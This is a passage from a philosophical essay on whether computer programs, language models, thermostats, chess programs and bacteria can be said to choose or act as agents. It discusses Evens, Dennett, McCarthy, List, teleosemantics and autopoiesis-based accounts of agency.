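This sets a stricter standard for an assemblage than Hayles does. She counts air traffic controllers and their computers as an assemblage because they exchange information, even though they share no internal code. But *Taroko Gorge* takes no input from its readers while it runs, so there is little exchange even by her standard. And belonging to an assemblage would not make the program an author, since the monitor would belong to it too and is not an author.

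### What Cayley takes from Evens

Much of this argument comes from *The Digital and Its Discontents* (2024) by Aden Evens, a philosopher and former programmer. Evens sets out the book's main ideas in *Digital Ideology* (2024), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. A computer's data and instructions are all bits, and everything it does consists of passing bits through logic gates, which typically take in two bits and put out one. Voltages are never exact, but the circuits are built to ignore small deviations. If 5 volts stands for 1, a gate treats 4.98 volts as exactly 1.

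Evens thinks this trick gives computers their power but also cuts them off from what he calls contingency, the fact that real things never completely conform to a rule. In an interview with Dartmouth (2024), he describes contingency as "the ever present possibility that anything might happen". Without it, he argues, software can't do anything truly unintended, because the programmer has already "sanctioned" every possible output.

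For *Taroko Gorge* this is almost literally true, since Montfort could have checked all 2,176 path lines. It is less clear for *Sea and Spar Between*, which Montfort wrote with the poet Stephanie Strickland. According to Hayles, it combines words from *Moby-Dick* and Emily Dickinson's poems into about 225 trillion stanzas, each with fixed coordinates. The same coordinates always give the same stanza, so the text involves no randomness, but Montfort and Strickland can have read only a tiny fraction of it. They sanctioned the stanzas only by writing rules that allow them. Cayley accepts that a deterministic program can surprise its author in this way.

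Evens also has to explain why being made of bits would prevent a program from choosing when being made of neurons does not prevent a person from choosing. On the Blog of the APA, he agrees that explaining someone's order of dumplings by listing the neurons that fired would normally be a mistake. He thinks computers are different because their higher levels keep the rigid character of the bits, whereas a brick building does not act like a giant brick. Sack (2025), in *Warren Sack reviews The Digital and Its Discontents*, asks whether the same reasoning would reduce English literature to the 26 letters of the alphabet.

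Sack's comparison is a good reply to the claim that a thing made of simple, discrete parts must be simple and rigid. It works less well against determinism, because the alphabet does not determine which letter a novelist writes next, whereas logic gates, given their inputs, determine what the computer does next.

### From word lists to trained networks

*Evolution* (2013), by the poet Johannes Heldén and the programmer Håkan Jonson, starts from one of Heldén's poems and gradually replaces its words and spaces. It uses a Markov model, which is essentially a table of how often one word follows another in a set of texts, here the ten books of poetry that Heldén had published. If, for example, "snow" follows "the" three times in the books and "light" follows it once, a program that draws from the table in proportion to these counts will write "snow" after "the" three times out of four. The table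 also counts stretches of white space as words, which Cayley considers a brilliant innovation.

Hayles describes a further step in which the program makes random variations and keeps the one that best matches Heldén's style. The seeds come from data such as the masses of distant planets and the number of cups of coffee per episode of *Twin Peaks*. Heldén told her that he felt "relieved" watching his words disappear, and that at its best the program came up with ideas he would not have had.

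Cayley sees only a database with some software around it, on which Heldén has made himself codependent. But two of his points against *Taroko Gorge* are weaker here. Heldén wrote poems and the program did the counting, so nobody wrote a list of the words that may follow "the". The selection also now depends on how Heldén used the words instead of ignoring them. It still looks more like the loan program's cut-off rule than like a choice. Heldén and Jonson set the goal of resembling Heldén's style, and Hayles agrees that the machine can judge its results only by how well they fit that standard, not as ideas.

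Cayley extends the argument to language models. He says that their inputs and outputs are related in exactly the same way as in *Evolution*, and he repeats Evens's description of GPT-3, an early large model, as "a database in the form of a neural network". He acknowledges that he can anticipate the effects of *Evolution*'s responses, whereas the internal workings of a large model are too complex for people to interpret. In a footnote, Cayley reports asking the chatbot Claude how much of its output a simple model of word frequencies could approximate. Claude answered 40 to 60 per cent, but this was a guess about its own output, not a measurement.

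"Database" is a misleading word for a language model, because a database returns what someone has stored in it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible sequences of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Almost none of these sequences appear in any training text, so a table of the ones that do would have no entry for the rest. A language model can compute a probability for any of them. It must somehow generalize from its training text, and studying *Taroko Gorge* can't show how it does so.

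Some of Cayley's premises also apply to language models. A language model handles words as numbers, and sampling by itself interprets nothing. But the model samples from probabilities that depend on all the text so far. Replacing "forest" with "zombie" made no difference to how the toy program picked its other words, whereas the same change in a prompt may well lead a language model to continue with a different kind of story. This does not show that the model understands either word, since the change might affect only statistical associations. However, the randomness of the draw is no longer enough to show that nothing was interpreted. Deciding whether anything was requires evidence about the network's internal representations.

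The claim that people supplied all the options also becomes much weaker, because developers fix the list of tokens but nobody writes the sentences. Cayley objects that tokens are often only fragments of words, and asks whether the words in the output are "really there". Sack's remark about the alphabet seems a fair answer, since novelists' words are also made of letters, which mean nothing by themselves.

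In her 2018 essay, Hayles had already considered a sceptic who says that the methods behind *Evolution* are not intelligent. She partly agrees, and points to neural networks as a stronger case. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After about 70 hours, it beat an earlier champion program 100 games to 0. The rules fixed its legal moves, much as Montfort's lists fix the words, but no person told it which moves to prefer. This is a good answer to the claim that everything in a program comes from its author. It doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero wanted to win, because its developers set winning as the goal.

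Hayles has since suggested that language models have an *Umwelt* of their own, related to ours. Cayley replies that an inert process with no definite body cannot have a world. He also argues that language models have no time, because a trained model is a snapshot, while a person writes at a moment of life that will never come back.

Someone can save a chatbot's conversation and restart it from the same point as often as they like, which no one can do with a person. This may be a reason to doubt that a model can tell the story of its own life, which is roughly how Cayley uses it. But it is hard to see why something that can be restarted couldn't choose. A man who woke up every morning with his brain in exactly the same state could still choose what to have for breakfast.

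### Would the argument rule out brains?

Suppose scientists could describe a brain completely as cells that fire under certain physical conditions. The description would not mention meanings, and each firing would follow from what came before. If such a description were enough to show that a computer doesn't choose, it would also show that people don't choose. The dispute about whether a deterministic system ever has a second option applies to both brains and computers. Cayley therefore needs to identify a relevant difference between them.

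Evens could appeal to contingency and say that no brain follows a rule as exactly as a logic gate does. But he argues that a random draw does not make a poem generator a chooser, and by the same reasoning small irregularities in neurons would not make a person one. He does mean more by contingency than randomness. He told Dartmouth that it involves "forces of spontaneity and creativity" beneath the order that physics describes. To rely on that, he would have to show that brains have such forces and that choices come from them.

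Physical randomness can also affect what a computer does. Cayley mentions that cosmic rays can flip bits in memory, but says this is rare and that engineers try to prevent it. Many modern processors, though, contain a circuit designed to turn physical noise into random numbers. If *Taroko Gorge* used one, nobody could reproduce its poems, but it would still pick words by their place in a list.

Once someone starts *Taroko Gorge*, it runs without further prompting for as long as the computer does. So the fact that computers do nothing until someone starts them is also a weak reason to call them inert.

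Cayley's most promising answer is about bodies. He writes that human language carries feeling because we live in a world that both nurtures and threatens us. This could well matter for choice, since a person who picks one option over another usually has something to gain or lose. But the argument now depends on having something at stake and no longer on bits or determinism, so an analogue machine with no needs would fail the test just as a digital one does.

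## A thermostat and a chess program: when is talk of belief and choice justified?

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", credits a thermostat with beliefs about the temperature of a room in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), though the thermostat has nothing to gain or lose from that temperature. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy allows it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He meant the example partly as a provocation, and John Searle called it his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers (quoted in Futility Closet, *Hot Air*, 2024).

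McCarthy thinks it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. If I tell you that Ann thinks the living room is too cold, you learn that the cold has put her in a state that will probably lead her to turn up the heating. You learn much the same about a thermostat if I say that it thinks the room is too cold. You learn more about Ann, who might also put on a jumper or complain, but McCarthy doesn't require a machine to have all of a person's mental qualities. He ascribes them one at a time and expects present machines to have only a few.

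An ascription can be legitimate without being useful, and McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. But doing so can help with a larger system. When it once became too hot upstairs in his house, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Talking this way let him list the possible faults without thinking about how each part worked.

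To stop people from ascribing beliefs to everything, McCarthy gives criteria for judging a set of beliefs as a whole. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, come from observation or follow from earlier beliefs, and, together with the machine's goals, account for what it does. If two sets account for the same behaviour, he prefers the smaller one. A stone therefore gets no beliefs, because it does nothing that a belief would help to explain. Complexity is not the main test, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, but it is hard to think of beliefs that would explain what the car does.

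Even if we accept that McCarthy's thermostat believes the room is too cold, his account gives us no grounds for saying that it chose to heat the room. He suggests that a machine intends an action if it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He calls an action free if it came from a belief of the form "I should do X now" and would not have happened if the machine had believed the opposite. Both definitions require a machine to have beliefs about its own actions, and his thermostat has none.

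### Three ways to predict a chess program

A chess program is a better candidate for belief and choice than a thermostat, because it compares possible moves before it makes one. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways you could predict the program's next move if you were playing against it. From the physical stance, you would trace the electrical energy through the circuits from your move to the reply. This would work in principle but take far too long, and people normally use the physical stance only for breakdowns, such as when the computer isn't plugged in. From the design stance, you would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part does its job. From the intentional stance, you would assume that the program wants to win and has information about the board, then look for the most rational move.

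If you attack the program's queen, for instance, you can predict without seeing any code that it will save the queen. The prediction can fail if the program has a weakness its designers missed, just as a design-stance prediction can fail if a chip burns out.

Dennett thinks it is misplaced to doubt whether the chess program "really has" beliefs and desires. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions are the same if we speak of stored information and goal specifications instead. Treating the program as an intentional system is a practical decision, and anyone who objects can refuse to do so "and accept its checkmates". He also calls the program's rationality "pinched and artificial", because it only plays chess.

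McCarthy thought Dennett still credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. For example, none could represent the thought that White might cramp Black's position by pressuring a weak pawn. McCarthy thought this limitation explained many of their mistakes.

### Are the beliefs real?

Dennett's 1971 definition sounds like instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only a useful device for making predictions. Dennett called his own view instrumentalism for some years. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett later called this "a tactical error" and said he had always been a sort of realist.

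In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find an object's centre of gravity by cutting the object open, but physicists use it to describe real forces. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs must be structures in the brain, while Richard Rorty holds that the patterns we describe as beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett places his "mild realism" between these two views.

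Dennett takes his test for a real pattern from information theory. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone can find that description. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions is much shorter.

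We can apply this test to chess. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves. If a program has 30 legal moves, recording the one it makes takes about 4.9 bits. If knowing that it wants to win narrows the 30 to 3, recording the move takes about 1.6 bits, which saves roughly 130 bits over a game of 40 moves. You also have to describe how to tell good moves from bad ones, which might take more than 130 bits. But you only have to do that once, and the program can play thousands of games.

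So there probably is a real pattern in the program's play, and it does not depend on who is watching. But we can't tell from the pattern what produces it. The same moves could come from a program that searches ahead or from an enormous table that lists a reply to every position, and by Dennett's test we would find the same pattern in both. A choice in the strict sense has to happen *because of* a belief and a goal. To find out whether a move happened that way, we would have to look inside the program, as Fodor would want.

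### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate how much better an intentional description has to be before we should use it. They describe a device by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. A thermostat can be described as a device that follows the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or as an agent with the goal of keeping the temperature close to the setting. These descriptions are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case.

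In other cases, it is clearer whether talk of wants is justified. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newtonian physics does. The Go-playing system AlphaGo contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent only takes saying that it wants to win at Go.

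Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare the two descriptions. The observer starts with a prior probability for each description, then calculates its likelihood, which is how probable the behaviour would be if that description were true. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.9 to the thermostat being a device and 0.1 to its being an agent. For a month, it turns on the boiler whenever the room is cold. Both descriptions predict this behaviour equally well, so the probabilities stay the same however long it continues. The observer would think the thermostat more likely to be an agent only if it did something more than nine times as probable for an agent as for a device.

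If the boiler breaks down and the thermostat turns on an electric heater instead, the agent description becomes more probable. We can assume that this response has a probability of 0.5 if the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room warm, but only 0.05, to allow for random faults, if it follows the rule about the boiler. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the agent description and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for the device description, so the probability of an agent is 0.05 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.53. If the heater then fails and the thermostat closes the shutters, the same two likelihoods raise that probability to about 0.92.

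A defender of the device description could add rules for broken boilers and broken heaters, but longer descriptions should start with lower priors. In the version that Orseau and colleagues consider ideal given unlimited computing power, each extra bit in a device's description halves that description's prior weight. So the more ways a thermostat found to keep a room warm, the more it would look like an agent.

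They tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent model, the triangle wants to reach a balloon, while in the device model it reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was almost 300 million times more probable under the device model than under the agent model. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent model. If the prior probability that the triangle is a device were 0.9, that second result would raise the probability that it is an agent from 0.1 to 0.99.

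But the triangle was a shape on a screen that the experimenters could move along any path they liked. It had no goal of its own when it went to the balloon. Orseau and colleagues say that their probability is subjective and measures how much sense it makes to call a system an agent. A result of 0.99 therefore does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that the system has beliefs and desires.

The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device model did better than an agent model with a fixed goal by a factor of about a trillion, but an agent model that allowed changes of goal did better than the device model by a factor of about 700 trillion. Similarly, a triangle that followed the walls came out as a device, but the agent model included only balloons as goals, so a triangle whose goal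 was to avoid walls would have had little chance of counting as an agent.

### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. They count a system as an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a commitment that the system itself does not determine. A frame of reference is a set of such commitments.

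Whether McCarthy's heating system failed depends on where we draw its boundary. The controller sent the right signal to the valve, so the system failed only if we count the valve as part of it. The source of an action also depends on which causes we include. A thermostat looks like the source of the heating if we consider only the room and the boiler, but less so if we include the person who set the dial. Whether the thermostat adapts depends on what counts as a change, since its output varies with the temperature while its rule stays the same.

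Goals are the hardest condition to define. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C might have that as its goal. Abel and colleagues point out that we could even say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which ones are meaningful. One candidate is Dennett's question of whether the goal helps us explain the system.

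They acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and that it is still unclear how to choose a frame. I think they go too far when they call the choice arbitrary, because they show only that several frames are available. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but there is good reason to measure it relative to the road when enforcing a speed limit. Some frames may be better than others for predicting behaviour, and attributing a goal to the rock doesn't help us predict anything that physics can't. Their argument also applies to people. They mention Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we may or may not count as part of the person. So if agency is relative to a frame, that does not make a machine's agency any less real than ours.

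### List's conditions and two levels of possibility

List applies his three conditions for free will (intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control) to both people and AI systems, and asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to think that a system meets each one. He argues that the first condition implies the second. When we explain a vote by the voter's preferences, we assume that the voter could have picked another party, and we make the same assumption about an AI system when we explain its behaviour this way.

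Determinism seems to rule out choice in an ordinary program, because the program's complete state fixes what it does next. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of philosophers thought that free will and determinism are compatible. Some of them drop the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. List keeps the requirement and argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

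Suppose a chess program's queen is under attack, and moving the queen or blocking the attack with a knight would be equally good. The program breaks ties with an internal counter, moving the queen if the counter is even and the knight if it is odd. A microstate is a complete description of the machine, including the counter, so each microstate leads to exactly one move. A macrostate leaves out such details. Here it includes only the program's information that its queen is under attack and its goal of saving the queen. The even and odd microstates share this macrostate, so either move can follow from it. The program therefore has two possible moves at the level of beliefs and goals, but only one at the level of the machine.

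This reasoning is correct, but it gives alternative possibilities to almost everything. A coin being in the air is also a macrostate, and either heads or tails can follow from it, so List needs his other two conditions to exclude coins. Causal control is a problem even for the chess program, because the counter settles which of the two moves it makes. The goal of saving the queen explains why the program responded to the attack, but not why it moved the queen rather than the knight. The goal would have more control if a different goal would have led to a different move, which experimenters can test by changing a system's internal states.

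List also thinks a choice can be predictable. He prefers non-alcoholic drinks, and because this gives him a reason for what he orders in a restaurant, his friends can predict his order, but he still chooses it.

### Does it depend on how complex the system looks?

A chess program considers the legal moves, scores them with an objective function, and makes the one with the best score. List denies that the program has free will, although this process looks like choosing. We can describe the program without mentioning choice, as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each board position to the next. We can also describe a thermostat as a simple mechanism. In List's view, we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a chooser gives a clearly better explanation. He thinks we often need to treat people as choosers to explain what they do, and that the same could be true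 of an AI system so complex that other kinds of explanation are not feasible in practice.

This seems right for the thermostat but less convincing for the chess program. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> legal chess positions, so nobody could write out the rule position by position. The rule can be stated briefly by saying that the program makes the move with the highest score, but List concedes in a footnote that this arguably keeps the language of choice. Dennett already thought in 1971 that the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. If practical feasibility is the test, those programs should have passed it.

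Whether an explanation is feasible also depends on who is explaining. Suppose an engineer invented a tool that made a chess program's calculations easy to follow. It would be strange if the program stopped being a chooser when the engineer switched on the tool. If "feasible" instead meant possible in principle, people would fail the test too, because a physical explanation of their behavior is presumably possible in principle.

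List's realist reply to this kind of worry is that our need for intentional explanations is evidence that a system is an agent, but does not make it one. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but having the licence is not what makes them able to. Likewise, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. On this view, the engineer's tool changes how much evidence we have but does not change the program.

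The reply works, but it also weakens his case against the chess program. A system that we can explain without mentioning choice may still choose, just as someone without a licence may still be able to drive. We can also see from a chess program's code that it stores the position of the pieces and ranks the outcomes of its moves. The stored position and the ranking look very much like a belief and a desire as List defines them. If a programmer lowers the value of the queen, the program will give up its queen more readily, so the ranking also has some control over its moves. A simple thermostat does much less internally, because it never compares heating the room with leaving it cold.

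List says that judgements of free will may come in degrees, so he could say that a chess program chooses in a very narrow way. If he wants to say that it doesn't choose at all, he needs another requirement. He could, for example, require intrinsic intentionality, meaning that the stored position is about the board for the program itself and not only for the people who wrote it. He does not mention this requirement in his definitions of belief and desire.

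### Systems that act only when prompted

Many AI systems do nothing until someone gives them a task. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should therefore see them as partners in collaborations that people start, supervise and manage, rather than as acting on their own. List replies that a system can make choices while it is active even if it spends the rest of its time on standby, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. He thinks taking the initiative is a matter of degree.

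Initiative does not seem to be a good guide to whether a system makes choices. A thermostat works all winter without a prompt, while a chess program waits for its opponent to move, yet the chess program is the more plausible chooser. Supervision doesn't rule out choice, since employees make choices about tasks their managers give them.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes the 1976 book of the same name by Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA. According to the summary, he treats deciding as a computation that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors. He concludes that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

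His own wording is less tidy. In a passage from the book quoted in *Judging Computation*, he says that computers can make judicial decisions and even psychiatric "judgments", but he objects on moral grounds: "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks."

The distinction in the summary also differs from the one between selection and choice. Someone who compares the prices of two identical lamps and buys the cheaper one has only done a calculation, but they have still made a choice in the strict sense, because they wanted to save money and believed that lamp cost less. A machine could likewise have beliefs and goals of its own and still have no compassion. Weizenbaum could accept that such a machine chooses its sentences and still object to making it a judge.

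## A swimming bacterium: is life what separates agents from machines?

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, does far less calculating than a chess program, but it starves if it fails to find food. Some biologists and philosophers think this risk of starving matters more for agency than any difference in ability. They argue that events can be good or bad for a bacterium, so it has goals of its own, whereas a computer has only the goals people give it. On this view, a bacterium can be an agent even though a chess program can't.

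### How *E. coli* finds food

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When one or more turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell "tumbles" on the spot until it points in a new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the average run covers 35 micrometres, and the average tumble turns the cell by 68° in a thin liquid.

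The cell can't steer, because the direction after a tumble is largely random, but it can run for longer when conditions are improving. It is too small to get much from comparing food concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90° in ten seconds.

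*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Krembel, Colin and Sourjik, 2015) explains that receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate attached signals a tumble by making the flagella turn clockwise. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY gets phosphate and the run continues.

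The memory comes from a slower process, in which one enzyme adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors and another removes them. Extra tags make the receptors more active again, which cancels the effect of the attractant. The number of tags follows the attractant's concentration with a delay of a few seconds, so it records what the concentration recently was.

Suppose a cell swims from a concentration of 100 units to one of 110. Its tags still match the lower concentration, so CheA is less active than usual and the cell keeps running. If the concentration then stays at 110, the cell adds tags until they match it, and tumbles at its normal rate again. If the cell instead swims from 100 to 90, it has too many tags and tumbles sooner. Over a wide range, the response depends on the proportional change, so going from 1,000 to 1,100 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 110.

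Krembel and her colleagues tested how much the tags matter by blocking the four places where they attach to a receptor, in all 16 possible combinations. Colonies with all four places intact spread about twice as far towards an attractant as away from it, while colonies with none intact spread equally far both ways. Blocking the places also made the receptors less sensitive, so the loss of memory may not explain the whole difference.

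### Minimal cognition or just chemistry?

The idea that microbes know something about their surroundings is more than a century old. *The cognitive cell* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's half-joking remark that "from the amoeba to Einstein is just one step". Hayles also counts all living things, including bacteria, as cognizers. Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, think crediting all life with cognition goes too far, because it doesn't help distinguish a rabbit's cognition from a carrot's.

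Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish between two things that *E. coli* does. When glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful, it switches on genes for digesting lactose. They call this metabolic adaptation, because the cell only changes its own chemistry. Swimming towards food changes the cell's location and coordinates sensing with movement, as nervous systems do in animals. They regard this as the simplest form of cognition, but say explicitly that they are not concerned with whether bacteria make genuine decisions.

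Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, say that bacteria decide. On their account, deciding requires measuring something, evaluating the measurement against a norm, and selecting between ways of operating. *E. coli* measures chemical concentrations with its receptors and selects between running and tumbling. The norm is built into the way its proteins respond, and it belongs to the cell because the cell makes those proteins and needs them to survive. Bechtel and Bich also apply this account to a single enzyme that speeds up or slows down a reaction when a molecule binds to it. If an enzyme can decide, then deciding in this sense requires no beliefs or desires and is much weaker than choice in the strict sense.

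Victor Sourjik, one of the three researchers who altered the receptors, supports the opposing view. He co-wrote a reply to biologists who credit every cell with consciousness. In that reply, *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) write that a bacterium "does not make a choice" because its current state determines what it does. They say that a few chemical reactions account for its navigation, and that chance differences in protein levels explain why individual cells behave differently. They also find no convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association. Some bacteria do respond to one change, such as a change in temperature, as if another, such as a change in oxygen, were about to follow, but natural selection built in that link, as it did for Hayles's wine yeast.

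The argument from determinism would count against people too, so the simplicity of the mechanism is a better reason for doubt. Biologists can predict the swimming from protein levels and reaction rates, and adding a belief about sugar would not obviously improve the prediction. A simple thermostat has no memory, but an engineer could easily build one that responds to how fast a room is cooling. Van Duijn and colleagues themselves cite research that describes the bacterium's tagging system as integral feedback control, a standard engineering technique.

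The philosopher Fred Adams has a different objection, which Sims reports and answers in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Adams holds that cognition requires concepts. Someone who feels a room getting warmer is also sensing the rising energy of the air molecules, but can think that the room is getting warmer without thinking about molecules. Adams sees nothing like this in bacteria, which he thinks have only hardwired responses to sensory information and no internal states that could be true or false.

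Sims replies that cognitive scientists study many abilities that don't depend on concepts, such as catching a high ball in baseball by running so that the ball keeps a steady position in view. Sims also proposes that intentionality comes in degrees, according to how far into the future a state is directed. A bacterium's states would then have a weak form of intentionality, directed only at what the bacterium is about to encounter. This is a reasonable defence of using the word "cognition" for bacteria, but it doesn't answer Adams's point about truth.

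### How a bacterium could be wrong

Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny compasses. The earth's magnetic field lines slope, and Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) describes how swimming along them leads the bacteria down towards the mud. Feser (2010) explains how the philosopher Fred Dretske interpreted this. In the northern hemisphere, the bacteria swim towards magnetic north, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. If the compass has the function of leading them to oxygen-free water, then its state means that there is oxygen-free water in the direction it points. If someone turns the compass with a bar magnet, its state still means this, but it is now false.

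This is an example of teleosemantics, the view that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. In biology, a state's function is roughly the effect that led natural selection to preserve it in earlier organisms. Nobody has to interpret a bacterium's compass the way people interpret a thermometer, so teleosemantics offers a way for a physical state to have intentionality that doesn't come from a mind.

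*E. coli* can be wrong in the same way. Krembel and colleagues used an attractant that the cells do not metabolize. If the receptors' function is to lead the cell to food, the cells that swam towards this chemical made an error, and not only by the researchers' standards.

Functions can be hard to identify, however. The magnetic bacterium's compass responds to the magnetic field and not to oxygen, so perhaps it only indicates north. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* sets out the philosopher Ruth Millikan's answer, which is to look at what uses the state instead of what causes it. The compass benefits the bacterium by moving it away from oxygen, so on her account its state concerns oxygen.

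In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same idea to monkeys that run up trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call means there is a leopard, because running up a tree is the right way to survive one, and the second means there is an eagle.

De Sá Pereira, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, objects that Dretske trivializes representation by extending it to bacteria. According to Sims, Burge distinguishes between whether a state is accurate and whether it helps an organism survive. An animal that runs from every rustle in the grass may live longer than a more discriminating one, even though most of its alarms are false. Burge tentatively suggests that real perception extends down to spiders and their relatives.

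### Does training give a language model's states functions?

Training, like natural selection, tends to preserve what works. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet". An internal state that becomes active when the subject is plural makes the model more likely to continue with "are", and training strengthens the connections that produce this state because they reduce errors. By the same reasoning as with the compass, the state has the function of tracking plural subjects. If the state becomes active for "The key to the cabinets", it is wrong. Dretske thought that both learning and evolution could give states functions, so the state could have this function even though the model did not evolve.

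It is harder to say whether any of these functions concern the world outside the text. A state that helps a model complete "The capital of France is" might have the function of tracking where the French government sits, or only of tracking what people write. A similar question arises about whether the bacterium's compass indicates oxygen or north. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token even when the writer was mistaken, which suggests that the functions concern text. But developers also reward many models for solving mathematics problems or writing programs that run. The case for functions that go beyond text is stronger for these models, because copying a common mistake doesn't count as success in those tasks.

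In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) examines the model's words instead of its internal states. If an ant happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, it hasn't said anything about Nero. Grindrod asks whether a language model is any different, and applies theories of what makes words meaningful, including Millikan's. On her theory, words have functions too. A word stays in use because using it in a certain way benefits both speakers and listeners, much as a monkey's alarm call does.

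Unlike the ant's track, a language model's output depends on a language that already exists. Grindrod argues that this is enough to make the output meaningful, and that it can be meaningful in more than a borrowed sense even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Grindrod thinks it implausible that models have mental intentionality, and so could accept the objection in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that meaningful words do not show a mind that means them. A model that writes "I refuse" may have produced a meaningful sentence without having refused for any reason of its own.

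### Having something at stake

Having a function also differs from having a goal. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't want to pump blood, and nobody would call it an agent. So even if training gives a model's states functions, the model would need something more to be an agent.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that this extra ingredient is autopoiesis, a living thing's ability to make itself. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. A membrane maintains that composition by controlling what enters and leaves, and the cell builds the membrane from its own proteins and fats. Each process depends on the others, and if enough of them stop, the cell dies. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it does not build the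 parts that sustain it.

Jaeger defines natural agents as systems that can define and pursue their own goals. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive, and no one had to give it that goal. An algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. A language model may find its own way to complete a text, but Jaeger says people set it that task. Better performance would not refute this argument, because the argument is about where a system's goals come from, not how well the system achieves them.

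*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses a more detailed definition that Barandiaran helped develop in 2009. It starts from the idea that an agent is "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms", and sets three conditions. The system must produce or sustain itself and separate itself from its surroundings (individuality), have standards that come from its own need to continue (normativity), and be the source of its actions (interactional asymmetry).

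Their model agent is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It makes its own components and membrane, which satisfies individuality. Sugar is good for it and some other chemicals are poisonous to it, whatever an observer thinks, which satisfies normativity. It also regulates its own movement, so it is the source of what it does, unlike a patient whom a nurse turns over in bed, who benefits from the movement but does not perform it.

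Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions. People build and maintain it, and the hardware runs the same way whether or not it is processing text. Nothing threatens the model if it answers badly, and its developers set the measure of error used to train it. ChatGPT partly meets the third condition, because it responds to prompts but also feeds its own output back into itself, and tools and planning software can make it less dependent on each prompt. They conclude that it is an automaton, a "library-that-talks".

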